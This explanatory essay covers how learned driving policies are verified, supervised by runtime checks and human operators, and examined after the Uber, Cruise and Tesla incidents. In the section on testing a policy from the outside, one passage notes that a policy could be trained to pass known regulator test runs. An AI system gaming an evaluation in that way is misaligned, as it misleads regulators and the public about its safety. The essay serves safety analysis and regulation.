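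The way a policy is trained can make it easier to verify. In the competition, two reinforcement-learning controllers steered a simulated robot round an obstacle. Engineers had trained one of them on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. A tool called CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify that controller and 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one. A company that wants proofs may therefore have to plan for them before training begins.

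A proof also depends on assumptions about people. In another test, a network advises a pilot who is descending towards another aircraft. When the descent began at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same network, they found a violation if the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closer. In traffic, a proof would need assumptions about how every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian behaves.

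### "Do not hit a pedestrian"

Even a perfect verifier needs a precise rule to check, and nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in camera pixels. The set X would have to contain every image of a street with a person in it, including people in wheelchairs, in costumes or half hidden by a van. Engineers use learned networks to recognise pedestrians largely because they cannot write a formula that separates these images from all others.

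The usual substitute is to take one recorded image and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's output. The proof covers some sensor noise but not a different pedestrian. The proven ranges can also be extremely small. One set of tests in the 2025 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one test that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and it draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly across a range of these five inputs, which replace thousands of pixel values with a few meaningful quantities. Three tools resolved all 21 cases, proving the estimates correct in nine and finding counterexamples in twelve. The proofs cover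 only images the generator can draw, and these were at most 64 pixels wide.

Engineers can state a safety rule in terms of positions and speeds instead of pixels. A proof that the agent follows the rule then assumes that the perception software has detected the pedestrian, which it may fail to do.

The rule also needs limits, because no moving car can satisfy "never hit a pedestrian" if pedestrians may do anything. A car that needs 18 metres to stop will hit a person who steps out 10 metres ahead and stays in its path, unless it can steer away. A provable rule might cover only people who were visible at least 18 metres ahead. But a verifier cannot define "visible" or decide how slowly the car should pass places where people may be hidden. Someone must make these decisions, which determine how much protection the proof gives.

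### Concentrating simulation on dangerous encounters

Simulation can examine far more of a complete driving system than current proofs can, but the policy must control the simulated car. Guan and colleagues warn against relying on scores that only measure how far a planned path lies from the path a human drove. A deviation of 30 centimetres gets the same score on an empty road as beside a cyclist, and in such tests the policy never has to deal with the consequences of its own errors.

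Ordinary simulated traffic also produces few dangerous moments. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out without looking in one encounter in a million, and that a car driven by the policy hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The collision rate is then one in 100 million encounters, so a billion simulated encounters would produce only ten collisions on average.

Accelerated testing makes the dangerous event more common and then corrects for the exaggeration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the pedestrian steps out in half the simulated encounters, ten collisions take only about 2,000 encounters. Each collision receives a weight:

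weight = real frequency / simulated frequency = 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002

estimated rate = (10 / 2,000) × 0.000002 = 1 in 100 million

The test produces the same estimate with 500,000 times fewer encounters. But the company has to get the real frequency of pedestrians stepping out from observed traffic. If they step out three times as often as it assumes, the true rate of these collisions is three times its estimate. Events missing from the simulator, such as a police officer disappearing behind a lorry, add nothing to the estimate however many encounters the company runs.

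A company can also train an adversary to search for failures, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. The search may reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. However, it does not produce a failure rate, which a regulator would also want, unless someone can estimate how often the adversary's situations occur on real roads.

### Testing a policy from the outside

Regulators often cannot examine a company's network, but they can observe how the network behaves. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the regulator write rules about behaviour over time in a formal language and score recorded runs against them. The score is the margin by which a run obeys or breaks a rule. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, a run that peaks at 47 scores +3, and one that peaks at 58 scores −8.

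The method reports the total score across all runs, the worst single score, and the average score of the runs that broke the rule. If 99 runs score +3 and one scores −8, the total is +289, but the worst score shows that one run broke the rule. Rules can also cover a sequence of steps, for example by limiting how long a car may take to return to its lane.

Sakano and colleagues tried this on two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for the racing game *Mario Kart* and one for a small mobile robot. They used the scores to adjust the rewards, then retrained the policies. Compliance rose by an average of 43.8% across six rules, but the worst violation became milder for only three of them. This is a warning for regulators that a policy can break a rule less often while its worst violations stay as bad or get worse.

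The method does not search for rare events. For the game, the researchers recorded 100 runs on a fixed track. Even if none had contained a violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. A company that knows exactly which runs the regulator will score can also train its policy to pass them. Regulators should therefore keep some test situations secret, even if they publish the rules.

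Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine sampling with the sets of possible states used in proofs. They train a model to predict where a policy will take a machine at each step. They then compare its predictions with recorded runs and draw a margin round each prediction, wide enough to contain the whole true path in a chosen share of runs. For N new starting states, they count the number V from which the predicted path, including its margin, avoids every unsafe state. The probability that a run stays safe for the chosen number of steps is then at least

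(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here α is the share of runs allowed to leave the margin, and δ allows for an unlucky sample. The researchers used N = 2,000 starts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every start passes, the guarantee is (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

The method's advantage is that it doesn't require the equations governing the machine. In a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, Ma and colleagues' policy kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while policies trained by other methods had none beyond 20. But an 83% guarantee would be far too weak for traffic, though the policy may be much safer than its guarantee. Calibrating a margin that fails only once in a million runs takes about a million runs. The guarantee also holds only if later runs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

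### Must a controller be verified?

The limits of current tools suggest an argument against learned driving policies:

1. Nobody may deploy a safety-critical controller that has not been verified.
2. Nobody can verify a large learned policy.
3. Therefore nobody may deploy a large learned policy in a safety-critical role.

Reinforcement-learning agents cannot currently be formally proven to drive safely. Requiring such a proof before deployment is too strict, because it would also rule out human drivers, who get their licences after a short test. Requiring that every action be foreseen would rule them out too. Regulators approve some medicines because trials show that they work, even when researchers do not know the mechanism.

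If "verified" means supported by adequate evidence, the first premise is much harder to reject, but the second no longer follows from the limits of formal proof. Waymo's injury record is strong evidence for the safety of its whole system on city streets, but it came from deployment, so it could not have justified the first driverless trip. A company has to prepare for that trip with simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving, and then begin with a small fleet under easy conditions.

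The comparison with human drivers is limited because a driving test works only if the examiner understands the kind of abilities it samples. An examiner who sees a candidate stop for one pedestrian can assume that the candidate will recognise another in a different coat. The candidate also wants to survive and has spent years learning how people move. A learned policy may have gaps that no competent human would have, as the Go program KataGo did. This is a good reason to demand far more evidence about a policy than about a learner driver, though that evidence need not be a proof.

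The comparison with medicines is closer, because a trial measures results in people who resemble future patients. But pedestrians cannot refuse to share the road with a car the way patients can usually refuse a medicine. Driving software also changes after approval, unlike a medicine's formula. The comparison therefore supports approving a particular version of the software for tested conditions and requiring new evidence after major updates.

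Aviation sets a higher standard. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the aerospace company Collins says that safety-critical aircraft functions cannot be approved without high-assurance design and verification methods. A common target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation therefore has to rely heavily on evidence about a system's design.

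The best reason for giving pedestrians less protection than airline passengers is that the alternatives to a learned controller differ. An aircraft maker that rejects one can usually keep a conventional controller with a strong safety record. A city that rejects a robotaxi keeps human drivers. At an average of 30 mph, they would have about one death every three million hours of driving. If the robotaxi's policy is much safer than they are, insisting on a proof leads to more deaths. Bragg and Habli also argue that excessive safety constraints can reduce overall safety.

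This answer doesn't apply where a company lacks good evidence that its policy is safer, as with freeways or a new type of vehicle. It also doesn't excuse a company from proving what it can. If a tool can show within minutes that a small controller never exceeds a limit, the company has little reason to rely on tests for that property. The same tools can also help when a policy is too large to verify, if a separate component limits what the policy can do and is small enough to verify.

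## Automatic checks that can overrule the policy

The main compromise is to let a large, unverified policy drive and verify only the runtime check that can overrule it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the designers of such a check can ignore comfort, speed and route, which makes it easier to verify than a whole driving policy. They also don't have to verify it again when the policy changes, because a proof about an unchanged check still holds. A crash record becomes weaker evidence of safety with every software update.

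A check has to act while a crash is still avoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 mph two feet from a wall, where any intervention would come too late. The main designs differ in how they judge the remaining safety margin and in what they do when it runs low.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs the policy with a plain backup controller. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists earlier uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies it to controllers such as those trained by reinforcement learning. At each step:

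1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A decision module predicts the state this action would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over, and the policy regains control only once the vehicle is safe and stable.

Suppose a car doing 20 m/s approaches a stationary lorry, and the backup brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. If the module decides ten times a second, the car covers two metres between decisions, so the backup must take over about 35 metres from the lorry.

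The backup doesn't need to drive well. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it is less capable so that engineers can analyse its behaviour. But a weak backup restricts the policy. If the backup brakes at only 4 m/s², it has to take over at 52 metres, even when the policy would have handled the situation well.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that reduces this drawback by switching between backups to suit the situation. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that relies on checks during operation, so the backup doesn't have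 to be verified in advance. With this design, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Shielding: removing unsafe actions

A shield compares each proposed action with a written safety specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close.

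An algorithm can compute the 93-litre limit automatically. It treats the task as a game against the surroundings and assumes the worst behaviour that a rough model allows, such as full inflow and no outflow. It works backwards from the forbidden states and removes every state from which the surroundings could force a violation. The shield then permits only actions that lead to the remaining states. The tank's game has 602 states, but a street with a dozen road users has vastly more, so a traffic shield needs a much cruder model.

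If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, with an inflow of three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102.

A shield also works with a frozen policy. The policy can rank its actions by preference, and the shield selects the first safe one. If the shield is used during training, it may replace unsafe actions before they do any harm, so the policy may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in that case the shield must stay on after training.

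### Barrier functions: correcting gradually

A control barrier function measures how much safety margin is left. For the car approaching the lorry, it can be the distance D minus the distance needed to stop:

h = D − v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed and b the braking the car can rely on. The car is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to what remains of it:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

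The engineer chooses κ (kappa). When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further. For this car, the condition works out as an upper limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ b(κh/v − 1)

If the policy's output is below the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the limit, the closest permitted value. The table compares the filter with Simplex at 20 m/s, using b = 6 m/s² and κ = 1 per second.

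| Distance to the lorry | Simplex | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | policy decides | acceleration of at most 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | policy decides | braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 40 m | policy decides | braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 33 m | full braking, 6 m/s² | full braking, 6 m/s² |

Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions make smooth corrections and interfere as little as possible. Jäger and colleagues object that safety filters can chatter, switching commands rapidly back and forth. Finding a suitable h is also much harder for a junction full of people than for one car and one lorry.

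### How far behind should a car stay?

The best-known written safety rule for automated cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its simplest part sets the gap a car must keep to avoid hitting the car in front, even if that car brakes suddenly.

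The rear car has speed v and takes a response time ρ (rho) to react. In the worst case it accelerates at a the whole time, covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder, which takes at most another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The front car has speed w and brakes at no more than B, so it travels at least w²/(2B) before it stops. The gap must cover the difference:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

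If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²:

| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response | 10.4 m | 33.4 m |
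| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 75.0 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Safe gap | about 43 m | about 83 m |

The quicker driver can follow at about half the distance. For comparison, the familiar two-second rule gives 40 metres at this speed.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this result for motion along the lane, and translates the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof.

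The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. It also assumes that the rear car measures the gap and both speeds correctly, responds within ρ, and can brake at b on that road surface. If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, the assumption about B fails. In the worst case, the rear car, 43 metres behind and braking at 4 m/s², would then hit it at about 51 km/h.

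An engineer could allow for this by treating every car ahead as already stationary, which raises the gap from 43 to 68 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane would then carry about 980 cars an hour instead of 1,500. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine which mistakes by others a car must be able to handle. The rule is meant only to keep a car from causing a crash, not from ever being in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid another that swerves into it.

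### Results in simulated traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a safe-distance rule with reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. The policy chooses whether to speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. If its choice breaks the rule, another network, trained without that action, proposes a replacement. The table gives the share of runs without a collision. In the "forced lane changes" column, nearby cars sometimes cut across on purpose.

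| System | Two lanes, normal traffic | Two lanes, forced lane changes | Merging, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no check | 8.6% | 5.0% | 97.3% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 89.1% | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Best-rated action that passes the check | 100% | 38.0% | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues' system | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |

In normal traffic, the check prevented all collisions by a policy that drove poorly on a two-lane road. With forced lane changes, the simpler form of the check failed in most runs. Even the full system had collisions in 13.4% of runs when the researchers added more lanes. If a neighbouring vehicle cuts in so closely that every distance is already too short, the check permits only keeping the current speed, which may be unsafe.

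A simple backup, such as the rule-based driver, may not be safe. In merging, the system that handed over to it crashed far more often than the policy with no check, although the two policies were trained separately. The conditions were also easy for any check, because the car never exceeded 10 m/s, which is slow for a highway, and the simulator gave it the exact positions of other vehicles.

Guan and Li's method of policy repair, which corrects a policy only in states from which it can still recover, belongs partly here. The original policy stays frozen, and a gate switches learned corrections on when the car appears to be heading for trouble. The researchers tested it on 1,708 simulated scenarios from recorded city traffic and compared it with ordinary retraining by reinforcement learning:

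| | Originally unsafe, now safe | Originally safe, now unsafe | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | – | 244 |
| Gated corrections | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| Ordinary retraining | 111 | 593 | 726 |

Retraining fixed nearly as many failures but created so many new ones that the total tripled. The gate limited new failures because it was open only 1.2% of the time in scenarios that were already safe. Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe after any disturbance it can recover from, but the proof assumes that the gate identifies recoverable states exactly. In the tests, neural networks estimated these states, so the proof does not cover the system as built, which had 13 new failures.

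Commercial practice is harder to judge. Guan and colleagues note that many influential learned driving systems keep safety filters, but also list runtime safety assurance among the field's open challenges. Mobileye published its distance formula in full, while Waymo has disclosed little about its validation layer.

### When the check misses the same pedestrian

A distance rule cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed. Suppose the policy's detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the check's detector misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss one obstacle in 10 million. If a tenth of the policy's misses have a cause that also makes the check's detector miss the obstacle, such as a fault in shared software, both miss at least one obstacle in 100,000, which is at least 100 times as many.

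The obvious remedy is to give the check its own way of detecting obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector without machine learning that groups lidar points into objects. The researchers use geometry to work out how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to be guaranteed to find it at a given distance. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that this detector finds, the check brakes the car.

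An earlier version of this check treated anything in its field of view as an obstacle in the car's path and could respond only by stopping the car completely. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the check use the lane markings detected by the learned system, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. They also prove that the check must not use data from any earlier stage that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both. In their test, a single learned driving model produced the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so there is some reason to doubt that the two were independent.

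The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, and it covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, but not a child running across the road. A detector that only checks whether an object is present also cannot identify a gap between traffic cones as the entrance to a closed lane.

### Braking for nothing

A more sensitive check catches more errors but also intervenes unnecessarily more often. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and wrongly triggers a stop once in a million decisions. A single car would then brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet covering four million miles a week at an average of 20 mph would have about 7,200 such stops a week, sometimes with another car close behind.

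Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the check slower or less sensitive, as Uber did before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But this also weakens the check in real emergencies. Waymo's cars have a low rate of being hit from behind, which suggests that needless braking is not a serious problem for them.

Braking can also be the wrong response to a real danger. In one of Guan and Li's scenarios, a car slows for a red light while another vehicle pulls into its path from the side. The original policy brakes harder and crashes. The repaired policy briefly accelerates and gets past with half a metre to spare, which a backup that can only brake could not have done.

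### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Stopping is not always safe. A stationary car may block an ambulance or be hit from behind, so designers often give automated cars a second fallback, pulling over. The car must then choose correctly between staying where it is and moving.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath it. The car then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

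In its recall filing that November, Cruise told NHTSA that its collision-detection software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic instead of remaining stationary. Exponent, an engineering firm involved in the review Cruise commissioned, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs the whole time, but the software had not kept track of her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the recall covered all 950 of its cars.

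The manoeuvre that dragged her was itself a safety response, not a reckless action by the policy that the safety system failed to stop. The car carried it out in the wrong situation because its perception was faulty. A human driver who had just felt that impact would probably have stayed put and got out to look. A rule against moving after contact with a possible pedestrian would have helped here, though it would also leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps. That seems an acceptable trade-off, since a blocked lane is usually much less harmful than dragging someone.

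### Does a check make an unverified policy acceptable?

The case for relying on checks can be put as an argument:

1. The check blocks every action after which the backup could no longer keep the vehicle safe.
2. Engineers have verified the check and the backup.
3. Therefore the vehicle stays safe whatever the policy proposes.
4. Therefore nobody needs to verify the policy.

The argument works if "safe" means exactly the property that the engineers verified, and if their assumptions hold on the road. That may be enough for a robot in a fenced hall with fixed obstacles. In traffic, the verified property may be as narrow as "does not hit a stationary object that the lidar can detect". The policy still decides everything else, including how fast to pass a row of parked vans and whether to obey a police officer. Hobbs and colleagues say that a check should add to confidence in the main controller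 and cannot replace it.

Even a check that sometimes fails can greatly reduce the driving needed to show that a policy is safe. To show by driving alone that dangerous failures occur less than once in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. If the check stops 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, the policy can produce one every million miles and still meet that target, and about three million miles without one are enough to show this. But the check must stop 99 in 100 of the dangerous actions this policy actually produces. A company that measures that rate with artificial faults, or on an older version of the policy, may greatly overestimate it.

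Engineers turned to learning because nobody can write a rule for every situation. A hand-written check has the same weakness, but it matters less for a check than for a whole driver. Driving well takes countless rules, but many collisions come down to speed, distance and braking, and a formula can cover those without distinguishing a cyclist from a mobility scooter. When no rule applies, a car with a check can also still rely on its learned policy, which a car driven entirely by written rules doesn't have.

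The weakness does return when danger depends on what things mean, not just on how far away they are. One of the five common-sense rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is to be careful in areas with limited visibility, and a formula for that rule needs an assumption about how fast a hidden child might run out. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, mostly without touching anything, so a rule about distances alone might never have intervened. Engineers can add rules for buses and cones, but the check then needs a learned network to recognise them. A learned check like Waymo's may cover more of these cases than a formula can, but its reliability has to be established largely by testing, as with the policy it supervises.

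## Human supervisors and the time they need

A company that can neither prove its policy safe nor rely on an automatic check to catch every error can still put a person in charge. That person may have one of three jobs:

- A driver who watches the road must notice the system's errors without any prompt and correct them at once. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere).
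- A driver on recall may look away while the car drives, but must take over after a warning. This is Level 3.
- A remote assistant sits in an office and answers questions that the car sends.

Remote assistants are too slow for a sudden emergency, because the software must first recognise a problem, send a question and wait for the answer. They can also be wrong, as one was about the school bus in Austin. Only the person in the driver's seat is worth considering as a safeguard for split-second decisions.

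### How long a driver needs

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's warning to the driver's first use of the wheel or pedals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of such studies, finds no single figure that fits all situations. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another collection of 1,143 takeovers, from four manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. Some of those drivers may have been professional testers who expected trouble.

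Drivers also vary widely in how much time they need. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports a mean of 3.98 seconds and a range from 1.10 to 16.30 seconds. A warning timed for the average driver therefore comes too late for many others.

Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they touch the controls. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two stages separately in 540 takeovers. On average, drivers took 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though regaining control took as long as 21.2 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers managed to brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites other researchers who recommend that in some situations the car stop by itself, without asking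 the driver to take over.

The table compares these times with the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears 25 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h.

| | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Longest reaction that still avoids the pedestrian | 0.8 s | 11 m |
| Average first response to a warning, 520 cases | 2.7 s | 38 m |
| Average time to react and regain control, 540 takeovers | 7.0 s | 97 m |
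| Slowest first response in the study with the 3.98-second mean | 16.3 s | 226 m |

A driver who has to be called back to the controls would hit the pedestrian before touching the brake. Such a driver can guard only against problems that the car detects many seconds ahead, such as the end of its operating domain. Some cars on the road give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars that warned their drivers only about half a second before the car left the lane.

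A driver who is already watching should respond faster, but *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that this driver often gets no warning. The driver also has to work out that the car is not going to act. Suppose a car approaching a red light at 50 km/h normally begins a gentle stop, at 3 m/s², 32 metres before the line. If one day it doesn't brake, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice and react, the car covers 21 of those metres. Even with firm braking at 7 m/s², it then crosses the line at about 21 km/h. Someone driving by hand would have started braking at 32 metres. A supervisor can avoid the problem by intervening early every time, but then the system does hardly any of the driving.

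### Why attention fades

These calculations assume that the supervisor is paying attention. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, explain why attention is hard to sustain. On a monotonous road, a driver with almost nothing to do becomes less able to respond when the car fails to act. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured drivers' brain responses and found that attention dropped early in an automated drive, apparently because the task demanded so little. It fell further over time, as it also does in manual driving.

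*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study that compared manual and supervised driving in a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Vigilance declined more under supervised automation, by an amount that varied considerably between the cars. Supervised automation may also impair steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers who had let the car steer were less stable after they took over, probably because their eye and hand movements were no longer coordinated.

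A better policy can make human supervision worse. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5% of them, so that one error goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers reduce the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver is now used to a reliable car and misses half of them, one error still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles.

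Carmakers try to prevent this with cameras that watch the driver. These detect closed eyes or a turned head more easily than a wandering mind. Another study in the special issue tested four algorithms for detecting distraction. They identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when the driver was not distracted, and one fell to 30% when distraction was high.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

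On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted Herzberg from the moment it detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
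|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

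Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators occasionally encountered them.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her required braking harder than 7 m/s², which Uber defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

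Uber's car planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact.

Braking during that suppressed second could have slowed the car a great deal, although a person could do almost nothing in so short a time. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the second began. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Even if the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take hold, full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 19 mph.

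Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with the emergency braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

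Supervision was therefore possible in Tempe, but it failed in a way Uber could have foreseen. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video from the cabin. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The software faults it found concerned classification, path prediction and limits that engineers had set on braking, so they are not evidence against reinforcement learning.

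### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, treats Tempe as an example of a wider pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the operator.

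Elish traces part of the problem to how authorities certify automation. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are known to respond badly to sudden handovers. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component left to blame. Elish sees this in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009.

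Tempe fits the idea only in part. The operator had enough time to prevent the crash and broke a rule against using her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber chose the one-second delay and chose to have no alert and only one operator, and blaming her alone would leave those choices unexamined. The idea fits much better where even an attentive driver could not have acted in time, because the supervisor then has a legal duty but no means to fulfil it.

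### The US investigations of Tesla

Whether a human supervisor has enough time to intervene is now central to American investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports that Teslas had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. In a letter to the company that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA counted 62 complaints. It asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to state how long before each violation the first alert came.

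A second investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

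The nine incidents undermine the assumption that the system will warn the driver when it needs help, but they do not show that it is more dangerous than manual driving, because they come from a fleet of more than two million cars. Drivers may also not be ready to respond. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 cases are a reason to test the monitoring independently, though they cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is.

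### The European decision

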